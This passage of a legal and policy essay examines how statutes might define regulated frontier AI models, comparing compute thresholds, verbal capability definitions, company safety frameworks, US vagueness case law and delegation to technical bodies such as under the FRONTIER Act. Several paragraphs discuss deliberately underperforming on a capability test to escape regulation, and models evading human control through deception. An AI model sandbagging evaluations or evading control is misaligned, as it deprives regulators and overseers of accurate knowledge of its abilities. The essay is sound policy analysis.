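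Clustering should be less of a problem for AI, because MTOPS measured speed, while training compute is the total number of operations. A training run spread over a thousand slow machines takes the same number of operations as one on a hundred fast ones. The other problems with MTOPS carry over fairly well: ordinary products overtook the limit, officials raised it without studying what they were releasing, and the formula became outdated. Supporters of MTOPS replied at the time that an imperfect benchmark was better than none, and it did give exporters a usable threshold for more than a decade.

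### How many models are above the line

AI compute thresholds can become outdated quickly. When President Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, roughly five times the compute used for GPT-4, no model on the market had reached it. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, the first model known to exceed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 such models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure could be as low as 60 or as high as 500, depending mainly on investment and on how many companies compete at the top.

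The European threshold of 10^25 covers more models. Epoch AI listed 33 above it and another 22 that might have been. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

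*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the biggest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10^27 operations to train, which is 13 times the American threshold and 130 times the European one. This is an outsider's guess, but even if it is three times too high, the biggest models are well past both thresholds.

These counts somewhat overstate the burden, since one company may account for a dozen models and can reuse much of its paperwork. But they show that a number chosen to single out a few unusual models will not keep doing so.

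### How compute and capability come apart

Covering too many models is mostly a nuisance, and a worse problem is missing dangerous ones. Developers can build a dangerous model that falls below the threshold in several ways.

Better training methods are the most predictable reason a fixed threshold becomes outdated. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, an ability that once took *C* operations takes *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. Epoch AI cites estimates of *g* from 1.8 to 5.3. An ability that required 10^26 operations in late 2023 would need about 1.7 × 10^25 three years later at the slow rate, still above the European threshold, or 6.7 × 10^23 at the fast rate, far below it.

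Some people would solve this by writing the law in "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods as economists adjust prices for inflation, but there is no agreed way to calculate it. After only three years, the two rates above give answers that differ by a factor of 25, and a developer and a regulator would each have an expert to defend the rate that favored their side.

Distillation into smaller models, which New York's original law covered, widens the gap. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* lists other methods with a similar effect, such as pruning, which removes parts of a trained model that contribute little. The EU's count includes operations used to generate synthetic training data, so it should include some of the compute used in distillation.

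Ability also depends on computation at the time of use, which a count of training operations leaves out. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and users can get more from almost any model by asking it many times and keeping the best result. A model that finds a working way into a computer system in 5% of attempts would succeed at least once in fifty independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An attacker can easily tell which attempt worked, so a weak model run many times is in practice a strong one, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

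Dangerous specialised models may fall far below the compute threshold. Researchers had MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and in under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to cover these tools would also cover many laboratories, and Heim and Koessler are unsure whether such a threshold makes sense.

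### Would a fixed score do better?

A legislature could keep the certainty of a number but base the threshold on capability instead, for example by covering any model that scores above 60% on a named virology test. An efficient or distilled model would then be treated the same as a large one with the same skill, and better training methods would not make the threshold obsolete.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the version of California's SB 1047 passed by the state Senate in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. Fixing the year was a good idea, because the standard would not have risen with the frontier as the EU's does. But the bill relied on benchmarks "commonly used" for leading models, and those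 change. To apply the clause in 2028, somebody would have to compare a new model with old ones that may never have been tested on the benchmarks then in use. Experts could disagree about that comparison, and a fixed number is supposed to prevent such disputes. The legislature later dropped the clause, which had widened the bill's coverage, and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which narrowed it.

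Naming one test in the statute would avoid disputes over which test to use, but the law would then depend on that test for as long as it lasted. Tests become less informative as models improve, and a model may have seen the questions in training. Developers normally want high scores, but if a score of 60% brings audits and fines, a developer has a reason to get 59%, and could train a model to do badly on the test while leaving its real ability largely intact. A compute threshold is harder to cheat in this way.

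The other difficulty is that a developer learns the score only after training the model, which is too late for any duty that should apply during training. A fixed score therefore seems a poor replacement for compute as the first test a law applies. It is more promising as a second test, for models that someone has already decided to examine.

### The number as a filter

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and less final its consequences should be. They propose that a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and test the model, and perhaps take some precautions that it can drop if the tests reveal nothing alarming. They compare this with American pollution rules, under which finding a contaminant above a set concentration leads to a fuller study of the risk. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly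 requires platforms with 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create.

I find this reply persuasive for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers lose some time and money and then go on as before. It is much less persuasive for dangerous models below the threshold, because regulators have no reason to examine models that the filter lets through.

Drafters can set the threshold lower to leave a margin, or give an agency a second way to bring a particular model under the law, as the EU does.

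Defenders also argue that new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models. If so, a high compute threshold lets governments learn of each ability early and gives them some time to prepare defences before cheaper models acquire it. That is a good reason to use compute in a law meant to keep governments informed, but a law meant to keep an ability out of dangerous hands needs something else as well, because the cheaper models will fall below the threshold.

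Heim and Koessler also expect legislators or regulators to revise the number as they learn more. The MTOPS limit was revised seven times, so revision alone doesn't guarantee a sensible number. The 1998 law was right to require the President to say what computers between the old and new limits could do. An AI law could require the same for models, and officials would then have to test some of them before raising the threshold.

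## The case for describing the capability in words

A compute threshold misses any dangerous model that took little compute to train. A definition in words can include such models. For example, a law covering any model "able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help" would apply to both a giant model and a small distilled copy, because the definition doesn't depend on how the developer produced that ability.

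### A verbal threshold in use

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply a threshold of this kind to one of its own models. Its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human intervention. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) A model is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

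On August 7 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company's testers investigated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, but the testers worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. They built a new test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met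 the threshold. It released the model with stronger safeguards two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

The model had reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, and nobody could be sure what that score meant, so a statute that relied on it would have been hard to apply. The verbal threshold still worked because any good evidence of the ability counted. OpenAI published the wording in April 2025, sixteen months before it had a model that might meet the threshold, and did not need to guess which tests would be useful by then.

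A definition in words is also harder to game than one based on a test score, because a regulator can use other evidence. If a developer trained a model to fall just short on one test, the regulator could still show that an expert had used the model to break into a system, or that an engineer had raised concerns about it in an email. To escape the definition, the developer would have to remove the capability or hide it from everyone.

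Lawmakers also use open wording in other laws, even ones that can send people to prison. The main American competition statute makes it a crime to act "in restraint of trade", and in *Nash v. United States* (1913) the Supreme Court rejected the argument that this was too vague for a criminal law. The Court reasoned that people often have to judge a matter of degree, and suffer if a jury later judges it differently. Kaplow's analysis of rules and standards gives an economic reason for accepting this. A detailed rule is worth the effort of writing when the same situation recurs often, while a standard makes more sense for rare and varied cases. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and each new model may be dangerous in a different way, so a standard may suit them better.

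But a new phrase about AI would lack the long history in the courts that "restraint of trade" had before Congress used it. The first developers it applied to would pay for the litigation that established its meaning.

The Astra case also shows how much room such wording leaves for interpretation. The successes that OpenAI described in its expert assessments involved one browser and one operating system, and it is unclear whether those count as "many" critical systems or whether the attacks covered "all severity levels". OpenAI read its own words cautiously, but a company facing a large fine could argue that two is not many. OpenAI also used two standards of proof, "cannot rule out" in August and the much stricter "meets" in September. A statute would have to choose between them, because in this case the choice would move the start of any duty by more than three weeks.

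OpenAI was also free to change the wording. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company said on August 18 it was rewriting the framework now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI may have good reasons to rewrite a document that mostly dates from 2023, but a threshold offers little protection to anyone else if the regulated company can redraft it just as its own model gets there. This is a reason to put the wording in a statute.

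### Two attempts at legal wording

Executive Order 14110 came closest to making a verbal standard part of American law. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly useful model, trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters. The model must also show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to the national economy or to public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of such performance:

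- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception or concealment.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this as a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold, since the model has to be good at something dangerous. The paper points out that nobody can determine objectively whether a model meets the description, as they could with a count of operations. In practice nobody had to make that judgment, because the reporting duty used the interim compute threshold for as long as the order lasted. The minimum number of parameters was an odd thing to include, because it would have excluded a small model however well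 it performed at the listed tasks, and covering such models is one of the main reasons for describing the capability in words.

California's SB 1047 instead described how good a model was in general. According to an analysis by the California Senate, an early version covered models above its compute threshold and any others that one could reasonably expect to have "similar performance capabilities". That wording gave no date for the comparison, so as training methods improved, it would have been hard to say which model trained with 10^26 operations to compare against. The May 2024 wording, described earlier, fixed this by naming the year, but legislators then dropped the clause.

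MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* attributes the clause's removal to a concern that the bill would, over time, cover smaller models with similar general ability, even if they did worse on any given benchmark. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi thought the removal severely weakened the bill and blamed industry lobbying.

The critics were objecting to what the drafters intended, since the clause was meant to catch capable models that needed less compute. But they had a point. Small models keep catching up with the large ones of earlier years, so the clause would eventually have covered software that wrote emails and computer code about as well as the best model of 2024, whether or not it could hurt anyone. The bill set a level of capability without specifying which abilities mattered. A clause about a dangerous ability can safely keep its date fixed, because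 a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent doesn't become less dangerous when it fits on a laptop.

### How the companies word their thresholds

The leading developers have had several years to work on this problem, and their safety frameworks contain the most detailed wording in use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the most recent of three such frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework dates from September 2025, and Anterola and colleagues reproduce its cyber threshold in their comparison.

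| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: the wording applied to Astra | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages"; a separate threshold for novel weapons | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. Critical: enabling experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the engineering without people | Uplift to people with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm at severe scale |
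| AI research | Replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Automating the work of any Google team that improves AI at comparable cost, or progress substantially faster than in the past |

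The thresholds for AI research are the most precise. Anthropic works through the arithmetic of "double the rate of progress". If developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make training three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9 times in one year and 81 times in two. Progress has doubled if developers achieve the 81-fold gain in one year. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires roughly a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months, so a model that tripled the pace of progress would probably meet Anthropic's threshold but not that part of OpenAI's. Two outsiders with access to the companies' records could check whether progress had sped up by the required amount, and they would have a reasonable chance of agreeing. They would still need some judgment, because Anthropic's threshold also depends on whether it is "plausible" that automation caused much of the acceleration.

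The biological thresholds are looser, and the companies do not agree on who a novice is. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The weapons uplift study by Gupta and colleagues, described earlier, excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the life sciences. A biology graduate is therefore a novice under Anthropic's wording but too expert for that study. Neither framework gives a number for "significantly" or "meaningful".

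Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows that footnotes can make a verbal definition much more precise. It covers a model that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need. The notes explain that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that the experts number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide, and that the weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. An official could work with this definition, though testing whether a model meets it is a separate problem.

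The precision probably differs because a company can track the speed of its own research but cannot ask a few hundred novices to make a weapon and count how many succeed.

The three companies treat cyberattacks very differently. Google DeepMind's sentence relies on "sufficient", "high impact" and "severe", each of which needs its own definition. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm results. A model that automated attacks on well-defended networks would immediately reach OpenAI's High level, but Google DeepMind could say that the extra harm was not yet severe. Anthropic said in 2025 that the right cyber threshold was "not clear at present", then removed the category in February 2026. It therefore has no stated threshold for the ability that led the US government to make it suspend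 access to a model later that year.

Anthropic's policy says that the company cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers instead make a "strong argument" for safety, and acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument.

None of this wording is ready to copy into a statute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks and gave each less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate, partly because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. It also found that the law is unclear about what would count as a violation of a company's own framework under California's SB 53. Anthropic keeps separate documents for complying with such laws, so California may never enforce the wording in the table.

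### What American courts require

A statute can contain words like "serious" and still be valid. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on noise that disturbed classes at a nearby school, and said that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language". The ordinance still gave fair notice and limited police discretion, because anyone could compare the disturbance with the school's normal activities.

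The looser test that *Hoffman Estates* allowed for civil penalties does not extend to crimes, where someone who mistakes the rule can lose their liberty and reputation. Courts also demand more precision from laws that restrict speech, because people who are unsure of the limits may keep quiet. That could matter to developers who publish their models for anyone to download. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer might argue that it also protects the numbers that make up a trained model.

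A law that imposes only civil penalties can still face the strict vagueness test used for criminal laws. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Supreme Court applied that test to a deportation law because deportation is so severe. Losing its main product is less severe for a company than deportation is for a person, but the company's lawyers would surely cite the case.

The most useful precedents for AI are two decisions from June 2015. *Johnson v. United States* concerned a law that greatly increased the prison sentence for possessing a gun if the defendant had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. These included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes using explosives, and any other crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of Samuel Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

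The Court's earlier decisions required judges to imagine the ordinary case of Johnson's crime and decide whether it carried a serious potential risk, regardless of what he had actually done with the shotgun. The Court had tried four times since 2007 to explain how to do this, and lower courts still disagreed. It now struck down the clause, holding that uncertainty about how to estimate the risk of an imagined crime, combined with uncertainty about how much risk was enough, made the clause too vague. The listed crimes didn't help, since they seemed to involve very different amounts of risk. The Court added that it did not doubt, as a general matter, the validity of laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did.

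Eight days earlier, in *McFadden v. United States*, the Court had considered the ban on drugs "substantially similar" to controlled ones, the law that had failed in one prosecution because scientists disagreed about a substance's chemistry. Stephen McFadden had sold "bath salts", which people took as stimulants. The Court held that prosecutors must prove either that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, even without knowing what it was, or that the defendant knew the features that made it similar to a controlled drug, even without knowing about the law. The Court said that this requirement eased any concern about vagueness, because it narrows the ban and limits prosecutors' discretion. It left the phrase "substantially similar" in place without defining it.

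### Legal certainty in Europe

EU law has a similar principle, legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear enough, and their effects predictable enough, for people to know their obligations and act accordingly. Rules can meet this standard while using adjectives such as "serious". In *Intertanko* (2008), shipowners challenged a directive that required countries to punish pollution caused by "serious negligence". The EU's Court of Justice upheld it, reasoning that negligence was already an established concept in national legal systems and that "serious" meant an obvious breach of the duty of care.

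European judges also expect professionals to take legal advice. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a supermarket manager for selling products that French law reserved for pharmacists, although French courts had disagreed about which products counted as medicines. Judges would have less sympathy for an AI company with a large legal department that claimed a law was unclear.

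For the EU, secrecy is a bigger problem than vagueness. In *Heinrich* (2009), airport staff ordered a passenger off a plane for carrying tennis rackets, which they treated as forbidden by a list the EU had never published. The Court of Justice held that the unpublished list could not bind him. So the EU could hardly copy the classified process in Executive Order 14409. The American order avoids this problem by making participation voluntary.

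### One phrase before a judge

Suppose Congress copied the central phrase of the 2023 order into a statute, so that duties applied to any model with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". How well would the statute work?

The government would first argue that *Johnson* is different because here a court can look at a real model, hear from the people who tested it and decide what it can do. The three listed examples also help the government. OpenAI could hardly claim that it did not know whether a model like Astra fell within the cyber example, and courts generally don't let someone a law clearly covers complain that it is vague for others. The companies that must obey the law are also well advised, which favours the government under *Hoffman Estates*.

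A developer's lawyer would reply that the phrase has both uncertainties that led the court to strike down the clause in *Johnson*. The phrase leaves unclear how to measure the risk and how much risk counts as serious. "High" could mean better than most people, experts or other models.

The word "tasks" makes this worse. Finding software flaws is dangerous when a criminal does it, but it is also the daily work of people who defend computer systems. To decide whether the task itself "poses a serious risk", a judge would have to imagine how people typically use it, which is uncomfortably close to imagining the ordinary case of a crime. The order's clause on modification adds another hypothetical, because it does not specify who would modify the model or how much they could spend. A change that is easy for a well-funded laboratory may be impossible for a student. And since the examples follow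 the words "such as", an official could add a fourth danger that no developer had thought of. With so few developers at the frontier, people could easily suspect the official of choosing the danger to target a particular company.

The phrase would very likely survive a legal challenge as the trigger for a reporting duty. It would probably also survive as the basis for a civil fine, at least for models that clearly resemble one of the examples. If it defined a crime that didn't require knowledge, it would be at serious risk of failing whenever qualified experts disagreed about the model.

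### How to repair the wording

The obvious way to fix a criminal provision is to add a knowledge requirement. Following *McFadden*, the statute could require prosecutors to prove that a developer knew what its model could do, for instance because its own testers had shown managers a working attack. This helps only if the statute describes a fact that someone can know. A developer can know that its model broke into a hardened browser, but it is much less clear what it would mean to know that a risk is "serious". A knowledge requirement also gives developers a reason not to test, so the statute needs a separate duty to run certain tests and keep the results.

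Better examples would also help with civil rules. The lesson of *Johnson* is that the examples should be similarly severe, so that a reader can work out what else belongs with them. Examples of what the law doesn't cover would help too, because developers could compare their models with both kinds. A statute might cover a model that designs a working synthesis route for a nerve agent and exclude one that explains, at textbook level, how nerve agents affect the body.

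It will remain unclear whether the definition covers some models, and developers should be able to ask about those in advance. American exporters can already ask the government how its controls classify a product before they ship it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the June order, calls for a voluntary framework through which AI developers could similarly find out whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". Such rulings give fair notice even when the wording is loose. They would need an expiry date, though, and a developer that retrained the model or gave it new tools would have to ask again.

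Safe harbours serve the same purpose without an individual ruling. The law sets conditions, and a developer that meets them is safe from penalties. An early version of SB 1047 worked partly this way, letting a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination" about a model. A statute could instead protect any developer whose model stayed below a stated score on an approved test. Developers would again be tempted to aim just below the threshold, so a developer should lose the protection if it knew, or had good reason to suspect, that the model was more capable than its score suggested.

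Together, these repairs might produce a rule like this: *a developer may not release a model that it knows can find unreported flaws in widely used operating systems or browsers and turn them into working attacks without human help*. "Widely used" would still need a numerical threshold, and an agency would have to handle requests for rulings. But a court could apply the rule to a model using test results, and a developer could tell what it had to avoid.

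The rule would also keep most of the advantages of describing a capability in words. It would cover unforeseen methods of attack, because it does not mention methods, but not unforeseen dangers, which the open phrase in the 2023 order might have covered. Drafters can deal with this by using both kinds of wording for different purposes. The open phrase can trigger a duty to tell the government about a worrying new ability, where a mistake would only create some paperwork for the developer. Legislators can add that ability to the list of prohibited ones once they understand it.

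## The case for letting a technical body write the test

Even a well-drafted ban on models that can break into "widely used" browsers leaves technical work to do. Somebody has to list the browsers, choose the flaws for the test and decide how many successful attacks put a model over the threshold. These answers also go out of date. When Astra reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, OpenAI's testers had to build something new. A legislature can't redo this work every few months, but it can state which danger it wants to prevent and let a technical body write the test and replace it when necessary.

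### A fixed danger and a changing test

American drug law has worked roughly like this for decades. Congress set the criteria for a dangerous drug, and officials keep the list of drugs that meet them. In the early 1980s officials took six to twelve months to add a drug to the list, and underground chemists stayed ahead of them by slightly altering banned molecules. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General ban a substance temporarily on 30 days' notice. Defendants who had made a stimulant called Euphoria argued that Congress could not hand over the power to define a crime. In *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, because Congress had told the Attorney General what to consider and had limited how long a temporary ban could last.

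*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes another list of this kind. The US Environmental Protection Agency keeps a register of known chemicals, and any substance missing from it is legally "new" and needs permission. An AI law could likewise treat a model as new until a technical body had tested it. Testing would then remove a model from the regulated class, whereas under the EU's definition a model can leave that class because a rival has built a better one.

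*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, do the testing. Each of its benchmarks would specify the data, the scoring, the conditions of use and the hardware. A chemical weapons test would check whether a model can design a new toxic molecule or propose a workable way to make one, since describing a known nerve agent proves little. If testing showed that a dangerous task could now be done on ordinary chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds immediately.

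CAISI has already found a security weakness that a compute threshold would miss. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), CAISI found that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which fall below California's compute threshold, were far easier to hijack than similar American models.

When an old test becomes too easy, the threshold on its replacement has to represent the same level of danger. Exam boards solve a similar problem each year by "equating" scores across different versions of an exam. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the law covers models scoring above 60% on a virology test, and that the technical body has written a harder one. It gives both tests to the same ten models, finds that those near 60% on the old test get about 35% on the new one, and sets the new threshold at 35%. It has to do this before the old test is saturated, because if all ten models scored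 98% on it, the body could not tell which score on the new test corresponds to 60%. Unlike a legislature, a body that tests models continuously can do this.

Equating doesn't justify the original 60% threshold. Experts may be able to estimate that a model raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen from 1% to 3%, but they have no special authority to decide whether the public should accept that increase. Ideally the legislature would set the tolerable increase and the experts would translate it into a score, but legislators have so far been reluctant to set one.

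### Who may change the definition

The EU has given the most power to an executive body. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold and add benchmarks by "delegated act", a binding measure that it adopts on the legislature's behalf. Article 97 grants this power for renewable five-year periods and requires the Commission to consult experts from each member state before adopting a measure. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can then block the measure by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission could therefore probably write a capability test into EU law within a year or so, but in late July 2026 the Act still had its original compute threshold.

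An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed that power in response to opposition and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027.

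The California Department of Technology's instructions make it unlikely to recommend a capability test. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* states that the department must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. A compute threshold is simpler than a test score and gives developers more notice, and outsiders can verify a score only if they have access to the model.

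The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has an even stricter check. A new definition of the models it covers would take effect only after a joint resolution of Congress, which is as hard to pass as a statute because it needs both chambers and normally the President's signature. Congress could not copy the European procedure, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision on its own. Congress must either let the agency act unless a new law stops it or, as this bill does, forbid the agency to act until a new law approves.

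The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) delegates more than either of the other American measures, splitting the work between a new official and licensed private bodies.

| Measure | Who changes the definition or test | Procedure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Consultation, then up to six months for objections | Up or down; can add benchmarks |
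| California SB 53 | The Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | A yearly report, then an ordinary bill | Up or down |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Congress | A joint resolution | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act, coverage thresholds | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Review at least every two years, a rulemaking, then at least 180 days' wait | Up only |
| FRONTIER Act, benchmarks | Private bodies propose, the Under Secretary approves | Licensing; a body with obsolete methods loses its licence | Stricter or looser |

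### The FRONTIER Act up close

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations: minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, licensing rules for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to matter. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office calls this rulemaking authority "narrow".

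The federal bill could still fix a weakness in the state laws, which let developers write thresholds too vague to break. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms. Regulations under the federal bill must cover how developers identify their risk thresholds, so the Under Secretary could require measurable ones.

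The bill gives the Under Secretary a much odder power over its own compute threshold. Section 3(f) requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold where it will best cover the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But it only allows the Under Secretary to "increase" the number, even though more efficient training is a reason to lower it. If models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations became dangerous, the Under Secretary could not bring them under the law. It is also unclear whether a later Under Secretary could reverse a mistaken increase.

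Letting the agency raise the compute threshold but not lower it is defensible. The restriction stops the agency from extending its own reach to universities and small companies, and the power to raise the threshold lets it exempt models that have become ordinary. The supercomputer limits needed raising for the same reason. But the sponsors could have protected small developers through the bill's revenue and spending thresholds and still let the agency lower the compute threshold.

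The sponsors' text, dated the day before introduction, also contains drafting errors. Section 3(f) refers to the compute threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 numbers its definitions 1 to 22 instead of lettering them. Since *l* is the twelfth letter, the reference matches the twelfth definition, "frontier model". The typeset page prints the threshold as "10✖26", which is literally 260 operations, while the text embedded in the same file has the intended "10^26". A court would very likely apply the intended meaning despite both errors. But the faulty reference is in the clause that grants the agency its power, so a company challenging a new threshold would start with that error.

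### Private bodies that propose their own benchmarks

The FRONTIER Act leaves testing to the IVOs. An organisation that wants an IVO licence must submit a plan that lists its benchmarks and methods and explains how it would keep them current. The Under Secretary may license it only after finding that every element of the plan is adequate. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire an IVO, which reports at least every six months. If technical progress makes the IVO's methods obsolete, the Under Secretary must revoke its licence.

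This design gives somebody a financial reason to replace a test that no longer works, which none of the other designs does. An IVO can also propose a better benchmark without waiting for a legislature or the Commission. How it would switch to that benchmark is less clear, because an IVO can lose its licence for departing from its plan. The regulations would need a quick way to approve amendments to the plan.

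The passing level is a bigger problem. IVOs have to judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model brings expected benefits of $50 billion a year and expected catastrophic losses of $40 billion, while another brings $1 billion and $2 billion. The first passes and the second fails, although the first model's expected losses are twenty times as large. Cost-benefit analysis often produces results like this, and some economists would defend them. But the bill leaves the most political part of the definition to a private contractor. The contractor would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate, at least for biological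 weapons.

Two IVOs could also use different benchmarks for the same ability and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the developer chooses which IVO to hire. The Under Secretary can set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to make every IVO run the same core tests.

Bullock criticised an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, for not making clear what would happen to a developer that ignored its auditor. The new text only partly resolves this. The developer must describe its response within 14 days, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The list of fines covers failing to hire, cooperate with or answer an IVO, but not refusing to follow its recommendations. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can issue an emergency order.

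### Limits on delegation in the United States

An agency that fills in a definition needs clear permission. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a 2010 rule on the energy use of "small electric motors". The Department of Energy read the term to include motors of up to three horsepower, while manufacturers argued that motors above one horsepower were not small. A court deferred to the department in 2011, but today it would choose the reading it thought fit the statute better.

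If Congress regulated "dangerous models" without saying who defines them, a judge might have to make the same choice about a virology benchmark. Congress can avoid this by explicitly telling an agency to define the term, but the grant of authority has to be broad enough. Permission to update a compute threshold probably does not include permission to replace it with a capability test, so the Under Secretary could not use section 3(f) to do that.

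The Constitution also limits how much lawmaking Congress can delegate. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and for several years lawyers expected the Supreme Court to make this test stricter. The Court declined to do so in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund, paid for by telecommunications companies, that subsidises service for rural and poor customers, schools and libraries. The challengers argued that Congress should have capped the amount the agency could raise. The Court held, six to three, that Congress need only make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power. A law directed at weapons or cyberattacks that could kill or injure more than 50 people would give an agency at least that much guidance.

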